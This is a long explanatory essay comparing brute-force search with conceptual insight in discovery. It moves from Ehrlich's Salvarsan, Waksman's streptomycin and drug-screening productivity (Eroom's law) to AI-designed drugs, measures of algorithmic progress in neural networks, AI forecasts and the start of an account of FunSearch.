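The German physician Paul Ehrlich knew that certain dyes colour only particular tissues or microbes. He reasoned that a chemical might likewise attach only to a microbe and kill it without harming the patient, like a "magic bullet". *Drugs That Changed Society* calls this hypothesis wrong but fruitful.

Ehrlich started from Atoxyl, an arsenic compound that had cured animals of the parasites that cause sleeping sickness. According to *The development of drugs for treatment of sleeping sickness*, chemists had been wrong about its structure since 1859. Ehrlich and his chief chemist, Alfred Bertheim, worked out the correct structure, which helped them make new variants.

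To find a drug for syphilis, Ehrlich also needed a way to test compounds. *A Review of the Reports on the Use Ehrlichs New Remedy* (Ballenger, 1910) lists three findings that made the drug's discovery possible: the bacterium that causes syphilis, the fact that apes and rabbits can catch the disease, and the Wassermann reaction, a blood test that usually showed whether a patient was cured. All three were less than ten years old. Ehrlich's team could now inject each compound into an infected rabbit and see whether the animal recovered.

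The successful compound, number 606, was already in the collection. *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis* reports that the team had set it aside and did not discover that it worked until they retested it, in 1907 by this account and in 1909 by others. Edison's carbon and Ostwald's iron had also failed their first trials. Doctors gave 606 to more than 20,000 patients before it went on sale in 1910 as Salvarsan.

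Ehrlich described his method as starting from a substance with some known activity, making derivatives and testing each one. *The Discovery of Penicillin* notes that, despite exhaustive searches, Salvarsan and a close relative were the only such drugs for bacterial infections for the next 20 years. The method had seemed likely to produce many more.

### Waksman's soil microbes

Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin by accident in 1928, when a mould got into one of his dishes and killed the bacteria around it. Selman Waksman, a soil microbiologist at Rutgers University, searched for such effects systematically. In 1937 he noticed that actinomycetes, a group of soil bacteria, stopped other bacteria from growing, and he suspected that microbes had evolved antibacterial chemicals by competing with each other. His laboratory grew one soil microbe after another, covered each with a layer of other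 bacteria and looked for clear patches where those bacteria did not grow.

The method soon produced antibiotics, including actinomycin and streptothricin, but these were too toxic for general use. By 1943 Albert Schatz, a PhD student in the laboratory, had isolated streptomycin. Henry (2019), in *Etymologia*, reports that two doctors at the Mayo Clinic showed in 1944 that streptomycin worked against tuberculosis. Waksman received a Nobel Prize in 1952 for the discovery, and Schatz successfully sued for recognition as co-discoverer.

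Drug companies copied the method, and the years from 1950 to 1970 became the golden era of antibiotics. *New Dimensions of Research on Actinomycetes* describes how the work then declined, partly because laboratories kept rediscovering the same compounds. Suppose one soil strain in 100 makes a certain antibiotic, and one in 10 million makes another. A laboratory that screens 10,000 strains will find the first about 100 times, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the second.

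### Testing the whole organism or a single molecule

In *phenotypic screening*, researchers test whether a compound changes a cell, tissue or animal in the desired way, such as by curing a rabbit or stopping bacteria from growing. They do not need to know how the compound works, and with antibiotics they often found out only years after approval. In *target-based discovery*, researchers test whether a compound acts on a particular molecule, usually a protein, that they think causes the disease. They can put the isolated protein in thousands of tiny wells and add a different compound to each.

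Target-based discovery became common after about 1985, when companies could use genetic engineering to make human proteins in quantity. It starts from an idea about biology, but researchers usually then have to run a very large search for a compound that fits the target. If the idea is wrong, even a compound that fits the target perfectly will not help patients.

### Two counts with opposite results

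Two teams have studied which method produces more *first-in-class* drugs, meaning drugs that work in a way no earlier drug did. David Swinney and Jason Anthony published their count in 2011, and Jörg Eder and two colleagues at the drug company Novartis published theirs in 2014. *Complementary Approaches to Existing Target Based Drug Discovery* compares the results. Both teams looked at drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and separated small molecules (ordinary chemical compounds) from biologics (mostly antibodies and other proteins).

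| | Swinney and Anthony | Eder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Years of approval | 1999–2008 | 1999–2013 |
| First-in-class drugs | 75 | 113 |
| Biologics | 25 | 33 |
| Small molecules from target-based discovery | 17 | 45 |
| Small molecules from phenotypic screening | 28 | 8 |
| Other small molecules | 5 | 25 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the definition of phenotypic screening. Swinney and Anthony included drugs found with any disease-relevant test on cells or animals, as UNC's *Two main pathways* explains. Eder and his colleagues required a test of many compounds, mostly chosen at random. They put 25 drugs in a separate "chemocentric" group because researchers had started from a compound with known effects. By this definition, even Salvarsan would probably count as chemocentric, since Ehrlich started from Atoxyl.

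The later period also favours target-based drugs. Eder and his colleagues found that these typically took 20 years from the first published idea to approval, so many projects from the late 1980s would only have reached patients after 2008. But this delay cannot explain the whole difference. The second count has 28 more small molecules than the first, and 28 more target-based ones. If the teams had classified the drugs from the first ten years identically, every small molecule added after 2008 would have to be target-based. But bedaquiline, a tuberculosis drug approved in 2012, came from tests on whole bacteria, so the teams must have classified some of the same drugs differently.

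Neither count includes failed projects, so neither gives a success rate. If three-quarters of all projects were target-based, phenotypic screening would have been about five times as productive per project on the first count, but only about half as productive on the second. Classing the chemocentric drugs as phenotypic in the second count would make phenotypic methods about twice as productive. Swinney and Anthony found that target-based discovery produced more *follower* drugs, which use a mechanism that an earlier drug has shown to work. This makes sense because the earlier drug has removed most of the doubt about the target.

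### Cheaper screening and fewer drugs

The tools improved greatly, whichever method companies used. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) quotes figures from a 2012 review by Jack Scannell and three colleagues. During the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. The cost of testing a collection of compounds against a protein has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s. DNA sequencing, which helps to identify targets, has become more than a billion times faster.

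The number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010, a total fall of about a hundredfold. Scannell and his colleagues called this "Eroom's law", reversing the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law.

A common explanation is that companies made the easiest discoveries first, the "low-hanging fruit". Scannell and Bosley object that people rarely say what the fruit is, and often judge how hard it is to reach by how much the research costs, which makes the argument circular. They also think this explanation underestimates how hard the early discoveries were. They accept that good existing drugs make new ones less worthwhile to develop, because a new drug has to be better than a cheap older one, but this does not make new compounds harder to find.

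### A better test or more candidates

Scannell and Bosley's own explanation is that companies have been using worse tests. In their model, each candidate has one score on a laboratory test and another for how well it would do in patients. The correlation between the two scores, ρ, is the test's *predictive validity*. A test with ρ = 1 ranks the candidates perfectly, and one with ρ = 0 does no better than chance. The laboratory advances only candidates that score above a cutoff, and testing more candidates lets it set a higher cutoff.

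In one of their examples, 10% of candidates are good enough for patients, and a laboratory runs four tests in a row, each with a pass mark that only the top 10% of the original candidates would reach. If every test has a correlation of 0.9 with the results in patients and with the other tests, the laboratory screens 22 candidates for each good one it finds, and 9% of the candidates it takes forward are bad. If the correlations are all 0.3, it screens about 739 for each good one, and 52% of those it takes forward are bad. From 100,000 candidates, the laboratory would end up with about 4,500 good ones and 450 bad ones in the first case, and about 135 good ones and 147 bad ones in the second.

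Real drug companies have far fewer good candidates to find. The next table uses the same model to show the chance that a candidate chosen by a single test will succeed in patients when only 1% of all candidates would.

| Candidates the laboratory takes forward | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 21% | 35% | 52% |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 28% | 46% | 67% |
| Top 1 in 1,000,000 | 35% | 57% | 79% |

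Raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 helps as much here as screening a hundred times as many candidates. Scannell and Bosley suspect that most drug researchers would consider a difference of 0.1 small, if they could detect it at all.

This could explain why research has become less productive. A test that predicts well soon leads to good drugs, so companies have less reason to keep working on that disease. They move on to diseases with poor tests, which they keep using because they have nothing better. Antibiotics fit the pattern fairly well, since a chemical that kills bacteria in a dish has a reasonable chance of killing them in a patient. In the mid-twentieth century, doctors also tried new compounds on patients much earlier in development. These trials were slow and often badly controlled, but they tested the compounds in almost the same way they would finally be used.

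Scannell and Bosley's mathematics is sound, but their historical claim that the tests got worse is still a hypothesis. Nobody can measure ρ precisely, because that would mean giving people a large sample of compounds, including the bad ones. Without independent measurements, the claim is open to much the same charge of circularity as the low-hanging-fruit explanation. They do have some supporting evidence in the rise in approvals from about 2012, which they attribute to better tests for rare diseases and cancers with simple genetic causes.

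### Medicines found with AI

AI can speed up the search for a molecule, suggest a target or try to predict what will happen in patients. It has progressed furthest in the search for molecules. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI as of October 2026. The closest to full approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis.

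Two Phase 3 trials, the large trials that regulators normally require before approval, enrolled 1,801 patients to test the psoriasis pill zasocitinib, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda’s zasocitinib proves ‘top-notch’ for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update*. After 16 weeks, 61% of patients on zasocitinib in one trial and 52% in the other had improved by at least 90%, compared with 5% and 4% on a placebo, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026). In June 2026, zasocitinib also beat Sotyktu, an existing pill that acts on the same protein, in a head-to-head trial. Over 35% of zasocitinib patients had completely clear skin, more than 2.5 times the rate on Sotyktu, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. Takeda, the Japanese company that owns zasocitinib, expects an FDA decision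 in the first quarter of 2027.

This result is strong evidence for the drug but weaker evidence for AI. Nimbus, which discovered zasocitinib, designed it with physics-based simulation as well as machine learning, so whether it counts as an AI drug is debatable. Its target was also already known, which makes it a follower in Swinney and Anthony's terms.

Rentosertib is a better test of whether AI can find a new approach. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* describes how Insilico Medicine used AI to pick the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The company went from the target to a candidate ready for safety studies in about 18 months, compared with the usual three to five years.

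A Phase 2a trial in China, run mainly to check safety, gave 71 patients one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 ml on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 ml on the placebo. But with fewer than 20 patients in each group, the margin of error is roughly as large as the difference of about 119 ml, judging by the confidence intervals in AJMC's *AI Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*. In September 2026 Insilico began a Phase 3 trial of 320 patients, each treated for 52 weeks.

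There have also been failures. A drug for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics identified with AI did not get past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

Researchers have used AI to choose which existing compounds to test as antibiotics. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* gives the example of halicin, which a neural network picked from a large collection after training on data about which molecules kill bacteria. This is the same kind of search as Waksman's, except that a computer does the first round, and it benefits from the same fairly reliable test.

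The overall success rates are still uncertain. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis in which 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in Phase 1, well above the industry average, but only 40% succeeded in Phase 2, which was about average. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, while Phase 2 gives the first real indication of whether a drug works, so these results would be expected if AI had improved the molecules more than the choice of targets. More recently, PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* (2026) reported that 45% of drugs from AI-based companies advanced from Phase 2, compared with 29% across the industry. The 40% and 45% figures are both based on few drugs. Ren Feng, Insilico's co-chief executive, says that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher success rate in patients,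 although he would benefit from saying they had.

Some companies are trying to improve the test itself by simulating patients. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* reports that one of them, BioinvestGPT, correctly predicted the results of five out of six major trials in advance. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the simulations work. If they prove reliable, Scannell and Bosley's model implies that they will matter more than another large increase in the number of molecules.

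### The space and the test

Chemists can generate drug candidates almost without limit. A common estimate is that there are about 10⁶⁰ possible small drug-like molecules, so companies can only ever test a tiny fraction of them. The final test is clear, since a drug either helps patients in a controlled trial or does not, but it takes years and can harm people. Companies therefore rely on substitute tests, such as measuring a compound's effect on a protein in a laboratory well. These are a much less reliable guide to the final result than Mittasch's small reactors, which measured almost the same thing that a factory needed, or a proof checker, which determines whether a mathematical proof is valid.

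### How many compounds they tried

Ballenger says that Salvarsan was called 606 because Ehrlich had tested 605 preparations before it. Others read the number as the sixth compound in the sixth series, in which case it doesn't show how many compounds were tested. *Phenotypic Screening in C. elegans* says that Ehrlich's team made 900 compounds. This probably includes work after the discovery, since Salvarsan's successor was number 914.

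Waksman's laboratory screened well over 10,000 strains from 1939 onwards, according to *Antibiotic Discovery*, but it is unclear how many it screened before discovering streptomycin. Both searches were small by modern standards, and both succeeded with a test on whole organisms and a good idea of where to look.

### Whether more searching could have replaced the ideas

Ehrlich probably did not need his theory of dyes to find a cure for syphilis, because he could have started from Atoxyl without it. But without infected rabbits to test on, his team would have had no safe way of telling which arsenic compound worked, even if they had made 10,000 of them.

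Waksman's decision to look in soil is a clearer case of changing the search space. Chemists had found the sulfa drugs in the 1930s after many years of modifying synthetic compounds, but they would have been very unlikely to arrive at a molecule as complicated as streptomycin that way. Soil bacteria had already evolved it. Once Waksman had the idea of looking there, finding streptomycin mostly took persistence.

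Identifying a new drug target takes conceptual insight, and modern companies have tried hard to make up for weak targets by screening more compounds. Eroom's law, the long decline in new drugs approved per dollar of research spending, suggests that this has mostly not worked.

### What a contemporary could have forecast

In 1910 Ballenger thought it much too early to do more than guess whether Salvarsan's cures would last. Anyone who accepted the cures could reasonably have expected a series of similar drugs within a few years, but no such series appeared for two decades. The same expectation would have been correct in 1944, because soil contained many more antibiotics and companies already had a cheap test for finding them.

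In 1990, the trend in drug approvals per dollar was a much better guide to future results than the increasing speed of chemistry and screening. Approvals per dollar had been falling and kept falling for about another 20 years, though the gains in speed would have led an observer to expect many more drugs.

Approvals are also easier to forecast for a group of drugs than for a single one. According to KSL, regulators eventually approve about 12% of drug candidates, a rate that has hardly changed in decades. A company with 20 independent candidates therefore has about a 92% chance of at least one approval, but it cannot predict which candidate will be approved. Insilico expects the Phase 3 trial of rentosertib to run until the end of 2029, a date that is easier to forecast than the trial's outcome.

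## Neural networks and language models: new ideas or more computing power

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a computer runs the network on examples, measures its errors and changes the weights to reduce them, so programmers do not choose the weights themselves. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are very large neural networks that learn to predict the next word of a text.

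Training a neural network is a search through the possible settings of its weights for one with a low *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network predicts. A machine makes and tests the candidates, whereas Edison's staff had to carbonise each new thread by hand. People still have to choose the network's design and training method, and researchers disagree about how much of AI's progress came from these choices and how much from more computing power.

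### From the perceptron to deep networks

Frank Rosenblatt, an American psychologist, introduced the perceptron in 1958. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. After an error, a learning rule shifts the weights slightly to move the total toward the correct side of the threshold. Others had already described artificial neurons, but Rosenblatt's learning rule was largely new. It let a machine learn to sort simple patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer.

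In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a perceptron with a single layer of units cannot learn some simple rules. For example, no such perceptron with two inputs can answer yes only when exactly one of them is on. Each weight would have to exceed the threshold on its own, but their sum could not. The perceptron must also answer no when both inputs are off, so the threshold cannot be negative. But if two weights each exceed a threshold that isn't negative, their sum exceeds it too, so no amount of training will find weights that work. Adding a middle layer of units removes this limit, but researchers had no good way of training one at the time.

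Backpropagation works backwards from a neural network's error through its layers to find which way to move every weight at once, using about as much computation as running the network three times. A programmer could instead nudge each weight in turn and measure the error again, but a network with 60 million weights would need 60 million runs for one small improvement. Seppo Linnainmaa published the general method in 1970, and Paul Werbos proposed using it for neural networks in 1974. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams rediscovered it and made it famous in 1986.

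The 2012 breakthrough in image recognition came mostly from an old idea that had become practical. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered AlexNet, a deep (many-layered) neural network, in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. Yann LeCun had used the same type of network in 1989 to read handwritten digits. The team trained AlexNet on 1.2 million labelled images in less than a week, using two graphics chips made for video games. Its error rate was about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. The team added some useful techniques, but earlier researchers had mainly lacked cheap parallel computing and enough labelled images.

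### Transformers, human feedback and checkable problems

In the mid-2010s the usual network for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which dates from 1997. It reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, which relates each word directly to the others through a mechanism called attention. Translation systems had used attention alongside older networks since 2014. The Google team kept attention and dropped the word-by-word reading, so that chips could process a whole passage of training text at once. The transformer was a new combination of known parts, and much of its value lay in making better use of parallel hardware.

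The modern form of learning from human feedback also dates from 2017. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements of which of two video clips looked better. Nobody could write a formula for a good backflip, so the researchers trained a second network to predict the judgements and used its output as the test of success. By 2022 OpenAI had used the method to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Machines had learned from human ratings before, but this method provided a test, with little human effort, for tasks that had none.

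Computers can often check answers in mathematics and programming. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 (2025) learned to write out long chains of reasoning through training that rewarded the chains leading to correct answers. Such trial and error with rewards, called reinforcement learning, goes back to a draughts program of the 1950s. But a model that solves only one problem in a million has almost nothing to learn from. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that human feedback and reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* credits 18 months of OpenAI's gains to this kind of further training, because the company kept the same base model throughout.

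According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years. The dates above fit this division fairly well, since the transformer and the modern form of human feedback both came in 2017 and became much more useful once models were larger.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use computing power have won by a large margin. He explained that researchers usually work as if the available computing power were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But the cost of computing keeps falling, and far more computing power becomes available in slightly more time than a typical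 project takes.

Sutton recalls that the computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game. *Bitter lesson* describes the pattern he saw, in which built-in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off and the breakthrough comes from someone who scaled up search and learning. Sutton therefore wanted researchers to build in only the methods of discovery, not what people had already discovered.

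The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*, objecting that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere and was still responsible for much of the progress. Networks like AlexNet can recognise a cat anywhere in a picture partly because people designed them to treat every part of the picture alike. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that scaling up keeps outperforming other approaches, but asks how wide a range of problems suits search and learning.

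Brooks's objection is weaker than it seems, because Sutton did not claim that ideas are unnecessary. The transformer is a human idea, but it is an idea about using more computing power and contains almost nothing about grammar. Sutton's lesson helps in guessing which kind of idea will succeed, but not when somebody will have it. It also rests on a selection of successes. His history leaves out the general methods that used more computing power and still failed, and there must have been many.

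### Counting the two shares

Researchers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. If a new method reaches the same loss with half the operations, they call it a twofold gain in efficiency. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated such gains from more than 200 published test results for models dating from 2012 to 2023. They started from a known formula:

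loss = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of weights, *D* is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. They then assumed that better methods raise the effective values of *N* and *D* by a fixed percentage each year, and looked for the percentage that best matched the results.

The operations needed for a given loss halved about every eight months. This estimate is very uncertain, and the uncertainty grew from a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months in the preprint to a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months in the published paper. At the central rate, methods improved about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, while the computing power used in training grew about a million-fold. In a separate calculation, Ho and colleagues attributed 60–95% of the improvement in performance to computing power and 5–40% to algorithms. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an earlier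 Epoch AI study of image recognition, found a similar pace, with better algorithms equivalent to doubling computing power every nine months.

Nobody had observed a 22,000-fold gain directly, and the data contained no gain above 10,000-fold. Older networks also improve less than one might expect when researchers modernise them without making them bigger. Ho and colleagues mention that Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network with modern techniques and cut its error rate by 60%, a good but not revolutionary improvement for 33 years of research.

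### One large change and many small ones

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions made up the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small transformers, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more computing the altered model needed to reach the same loss. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. A transformer with all of them was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, although multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7. Adding published estimates for three improvements they had not tested raised the total gain to about 76-fold, which left a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

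They found most of it by training LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the trend continues up to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the gains since the LSTM are as follows.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
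|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between weights and training text | 3.7× | 16% |
| All the smaller changes together | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

(The shares use logarithms, because the gains multiply.)

The better balance corrected a mistake. In 2020 a team at OpenAI published a rule for dividing a growing computing budget between more weights and more text. The rule put too much into weights, partly because the team had taken its measurements on small models. DeepMind published a better rule in 2022. Like the Wrights' old coefficient for air pressure, the wrong rule caused little error in small tests and more as people built bigger machines.

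The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and it depends on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, about five orders of magnitude short of the budgets in question. Gundlach and colleagues also found very little earlier work on scaling up LSTMs, and more careful tuning might narrow the gap. The figure of 352 could easily be far off. The finding that the transformer's lead widens with size seems safer, since it showed up within the experiments.

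### When an advantage grows with scale

When a new design's advantage grows with computing power, credit for progress cannot be divided cleanly between the two. Suppose a new design running on 10¹⁶ operations performs as well as the old one running on 10 times as many, and that this multiple doubles each time the budget grows tenfold. At 10²² operations, the multiple is 640. A laboratory that moves from the old design at the small budget to the new one at the large budget has made progress equivalent to multiplying its original computing power by 640 million.

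If the laboratory changes the design first, the new design accounts for a factor of 10 and the bigger budget for the remaining 64 million. If it raises the budget first, the budget accounts for a factor of a million and the design for 640. On a logarithmic scale, the design's share is 11% in the first case and 32% in the second, though the start and finish are identical. Ho and his colleagues used a standard method that averages over the possible orders, which here would give about 22%. Averaging is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't remove the problem that each change made the other more effective.

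The same effect can look like a steady stream of inventions. Computing budgets for notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year, so in this example the measured advantage over the old design would grow by about 50% a year even if researchers had invented nothing new. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a modern transformer whose design stayed the same would appear to improve by 63% a year measured against the LSTM, and not at all measured against a plain transformer.

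This also explains much of the disagreement about the transformer. Ho and his colleagues estimated its advantage over older designs at only 8.4 times at 10²² operations, because their model assumed that it lowered the loss by a fixed percentage. Under that assumption, the advantage hardly grew with scale, reaching just 9.6 times at 10²⁵ operations. More recent estimates often have the same limitation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a four- or fivefold yearly gain for two families of models, but has too little data to test whether the gain depends on scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* adds that three well-known estimates that agree closely measure different things.

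### Better data

Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training text. Beren argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that the term is a misleading name for whatever progress computing power doesn't explain. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by training small models with every combination of seven model designs and seven text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer text was worth a factor of 12 and newer designs a factor of 3.7.

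These figures leave out the largest change, because the oldest design in the comparison was already a transformer. The gains also overlap, since multiplying 12 by 3.7 gives 44, but Patel and Han report a joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. They warn that careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor material too. Efficiency scores on small models also don't measure the main benefit of many design changes, which, according to Patel and Han, was to keep very large training runs from breaking down.

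Anson Ho has since become more doubtful about his earlier method. In his article for Epoch AI, he guesses that efficiency now improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. He says much of the improvement may come from better data and from scaling up a handful of older inventions.

### The space and the test

In the search for a network's weights, the space and the test are about as clear as they can be, and a computer handles both. Researchers looking for a better design also have a clear test in principle: they can train the network and measure the loss. But they can afford very few full-sized runs, so they try most ideas on small models first. Like drug companies, they rely on a cheap test in place of an expensive one. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations "look good at small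 scale, but don't look good at large scale." It is harder to notice when a small test wrongly rejects an idea, because a laboratory that drops the idea never learns how it would have done in a large model.

### How many designs they tried

AlexNet's training adjusted its 60 million weights roughly 840,000 times in under a week. BASF took years to run its 20,000 catalyst tests.

Nobody has counted the designs that researchers tried, since laboratories rarely publish failures. Ho and his colleagues found more than 400 language models in about 200 papers, which is a minimum for the number tried. Two years before the transformer appeared, Klaus Greff's group reported that it had run 5,400 experiments on variants of the LSTM and found none significantly better than the standard version.

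### Whether more searching could have replaced the ideas

More computing power could not have replaced backpropagation. Without it, each step in training a network the size of AlexNet would take about 20 million times as much work, and modern models are thousands of times larger.

The transformer is a closer case. If it was worth a factor of 352 in 2023, and budgets were growing 4.1-fold a year, then LSTMs would have reached the same performance at least four years later. The delay would probably have been longer, because an LSTM has to process text in order and cannot use thousands of chips as efficiently. Investors might also have been slower to pay for disappointing models. Greff's experiments suggest that a more thorough search among LSTMs would not have led to the transformer. But attention was already in use and several groups were looking for ways to train faster, so someone else would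 quite likely have thought of the transformer within a few years.

Graphics chips and reasoning training needed the least new thinking. In both cases researchers had the main idea decades before they had machines or models good enough to make it work.

### What a contemporary could have forecast

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer project on "artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College. Ten people would spend two months studying how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. The proposers expected "a significant advance" in at least one of these areas. Armstrong and colleagues consider the plan well organised and the four men the best experts available. They think the forecast would have seemed the most reliable of its day, but it was badly wrong. The four had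 solved hard mathematical problems with computers and had no reason yet to suspect that ordinary language would be much harder. Rochester's machine, the IBM 701, had a memory of 73,728 bits, about nine kilobytes.

Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to the field, predicted that its optimism would fade, and it did. He thought AI went through a cycle of early success, lofty claims and unexpected difficulties. But he also claimed that computers could not deal with the ambiguity of human language, which language models now handle quite well.

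In 1998 Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions a second to do the work of the human retina. Because the brain is about 75,000 times heavier, he put its power at roughly 100 trillion instructions a second, and he expected cheap machines to reach this speed in the 2020s. He was about right on the hardware, since a good graphics card for games now has roughly that speed. But he had estimated the computing power needed to run a brain, and a neural network must also be trained to set its weights. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10²³ operations, or about 32 years of computing at the speed Moravec predicted.

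Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 dated forecasts of AI with human-level abilities, made between 1950 and 2012. Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year, taking the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range. The dates up to 2100 had a standard deviation of about 26 years. More than a third of the forecasts put AI about 15 to 25 years away, including 21 of the 62 by experts and 13 of the 33 by other people. The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Only 12 of 55 dates fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy, so the data did not support the common joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death.

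The 26-year figure somewhat overstates the disagreement. If people had made forecasts at an even rate throughout those 62 years and all said "in 20 years", the predicted dates would still have had a standard deviation of about 18 years, despite the forecasters' perfect, if useless, agreement. The lack of any visible difference between experts' and non-experts' forecasts is stronger evidence that the experts' knowledge was not helping them.

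Armstrong and Sotala did not score forecasts based on grind separately from those based on insight, but individual cases suggest that the two kinds go wrong in different ways. Forecasters who relied on grind, like Moravec, could be right about the speed of computers and still have no good reason to think that speed was enough for AI. Armstrong and Sotala found that many of them gave no such reason. Forecasters who thought AI needed an insight, such as the physicist David Deutsch, who believed a new theory of knowledge had to come first, usually gave no date, so their forecasts can't be proved wrong. These skeptics did better than the optimists for about half a century. Since 2012, forecasts of capabilities based on more computing power have done much better than warnings that neural networks were about to stall.

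By 2020 researchers could use smaller models to forecast a larger model's loss fairly accurately, but not its abilities. That year Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast from computing power when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that she estimated how much computing power such AI would need and how fast the industry was approaching that amount. Her forecast centred on the 2050s. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) credits her with foreseeing the boom in scaling but says the date no longer seems plausible.

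Cotra's largest error seems to have been her estimate of how fast algorithms improve. The only study available to her, on image recognition, found that the required computing halved about every 16 months, twice as long as Ho's later figure for language. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, readers and the author argue about whether this one number spoiled the forecast, or whether social pressure would have pushed her towards a respectable-sounding date anyway. She shortened her forecast before ChatGPT came out, mostly because of further thought and discussion rather than new events. The dates that have replaced hers are also forecasts, so it is too early to say by how many years she was wrong.

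## AI systems that search for inventions and proofs

In most of the cases so far, people decided what to try next. AI systems can now propose candidates as well as test them, and in 2026 they solved mathematical problems that experts had worked on for decades. They have been less successful, or at least less clearly successful, on problems whose answers a computer cannot check.

### FunSearch step by step

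FunSearch looks for mathematical constructions by writing programs. Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). One problem they worked on resembles the card game Set, in which each card has four features with three possible values each. Three cards form a "set" if, on every feature, they are all alike or all different. The largest collection of cards that contains no set has 20 of the 81 cards.

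Mathematicians ask the same question about cards with more features. With eight features there are 6,561 cards, and the number of possible collections has 1,976 digits. FunSearch did not search through these collections directly.

1. The researchers wrote a short program that goes through the cards in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a set. They left the rule for assigning priorities almost blank.
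2. A language model received a couple of the better rules found so far and wrote a new one.
3. An automatic test ran the program with the new rule and counted the cards in the resulting collection. It threw out programs that crashed or took too long.
4. The system stored the remaining rules with their scores and mostly picked high-scoring ones as examples for the next round. It kept several separate groups of rules, so that one mediocre approach could not take over the whole search.

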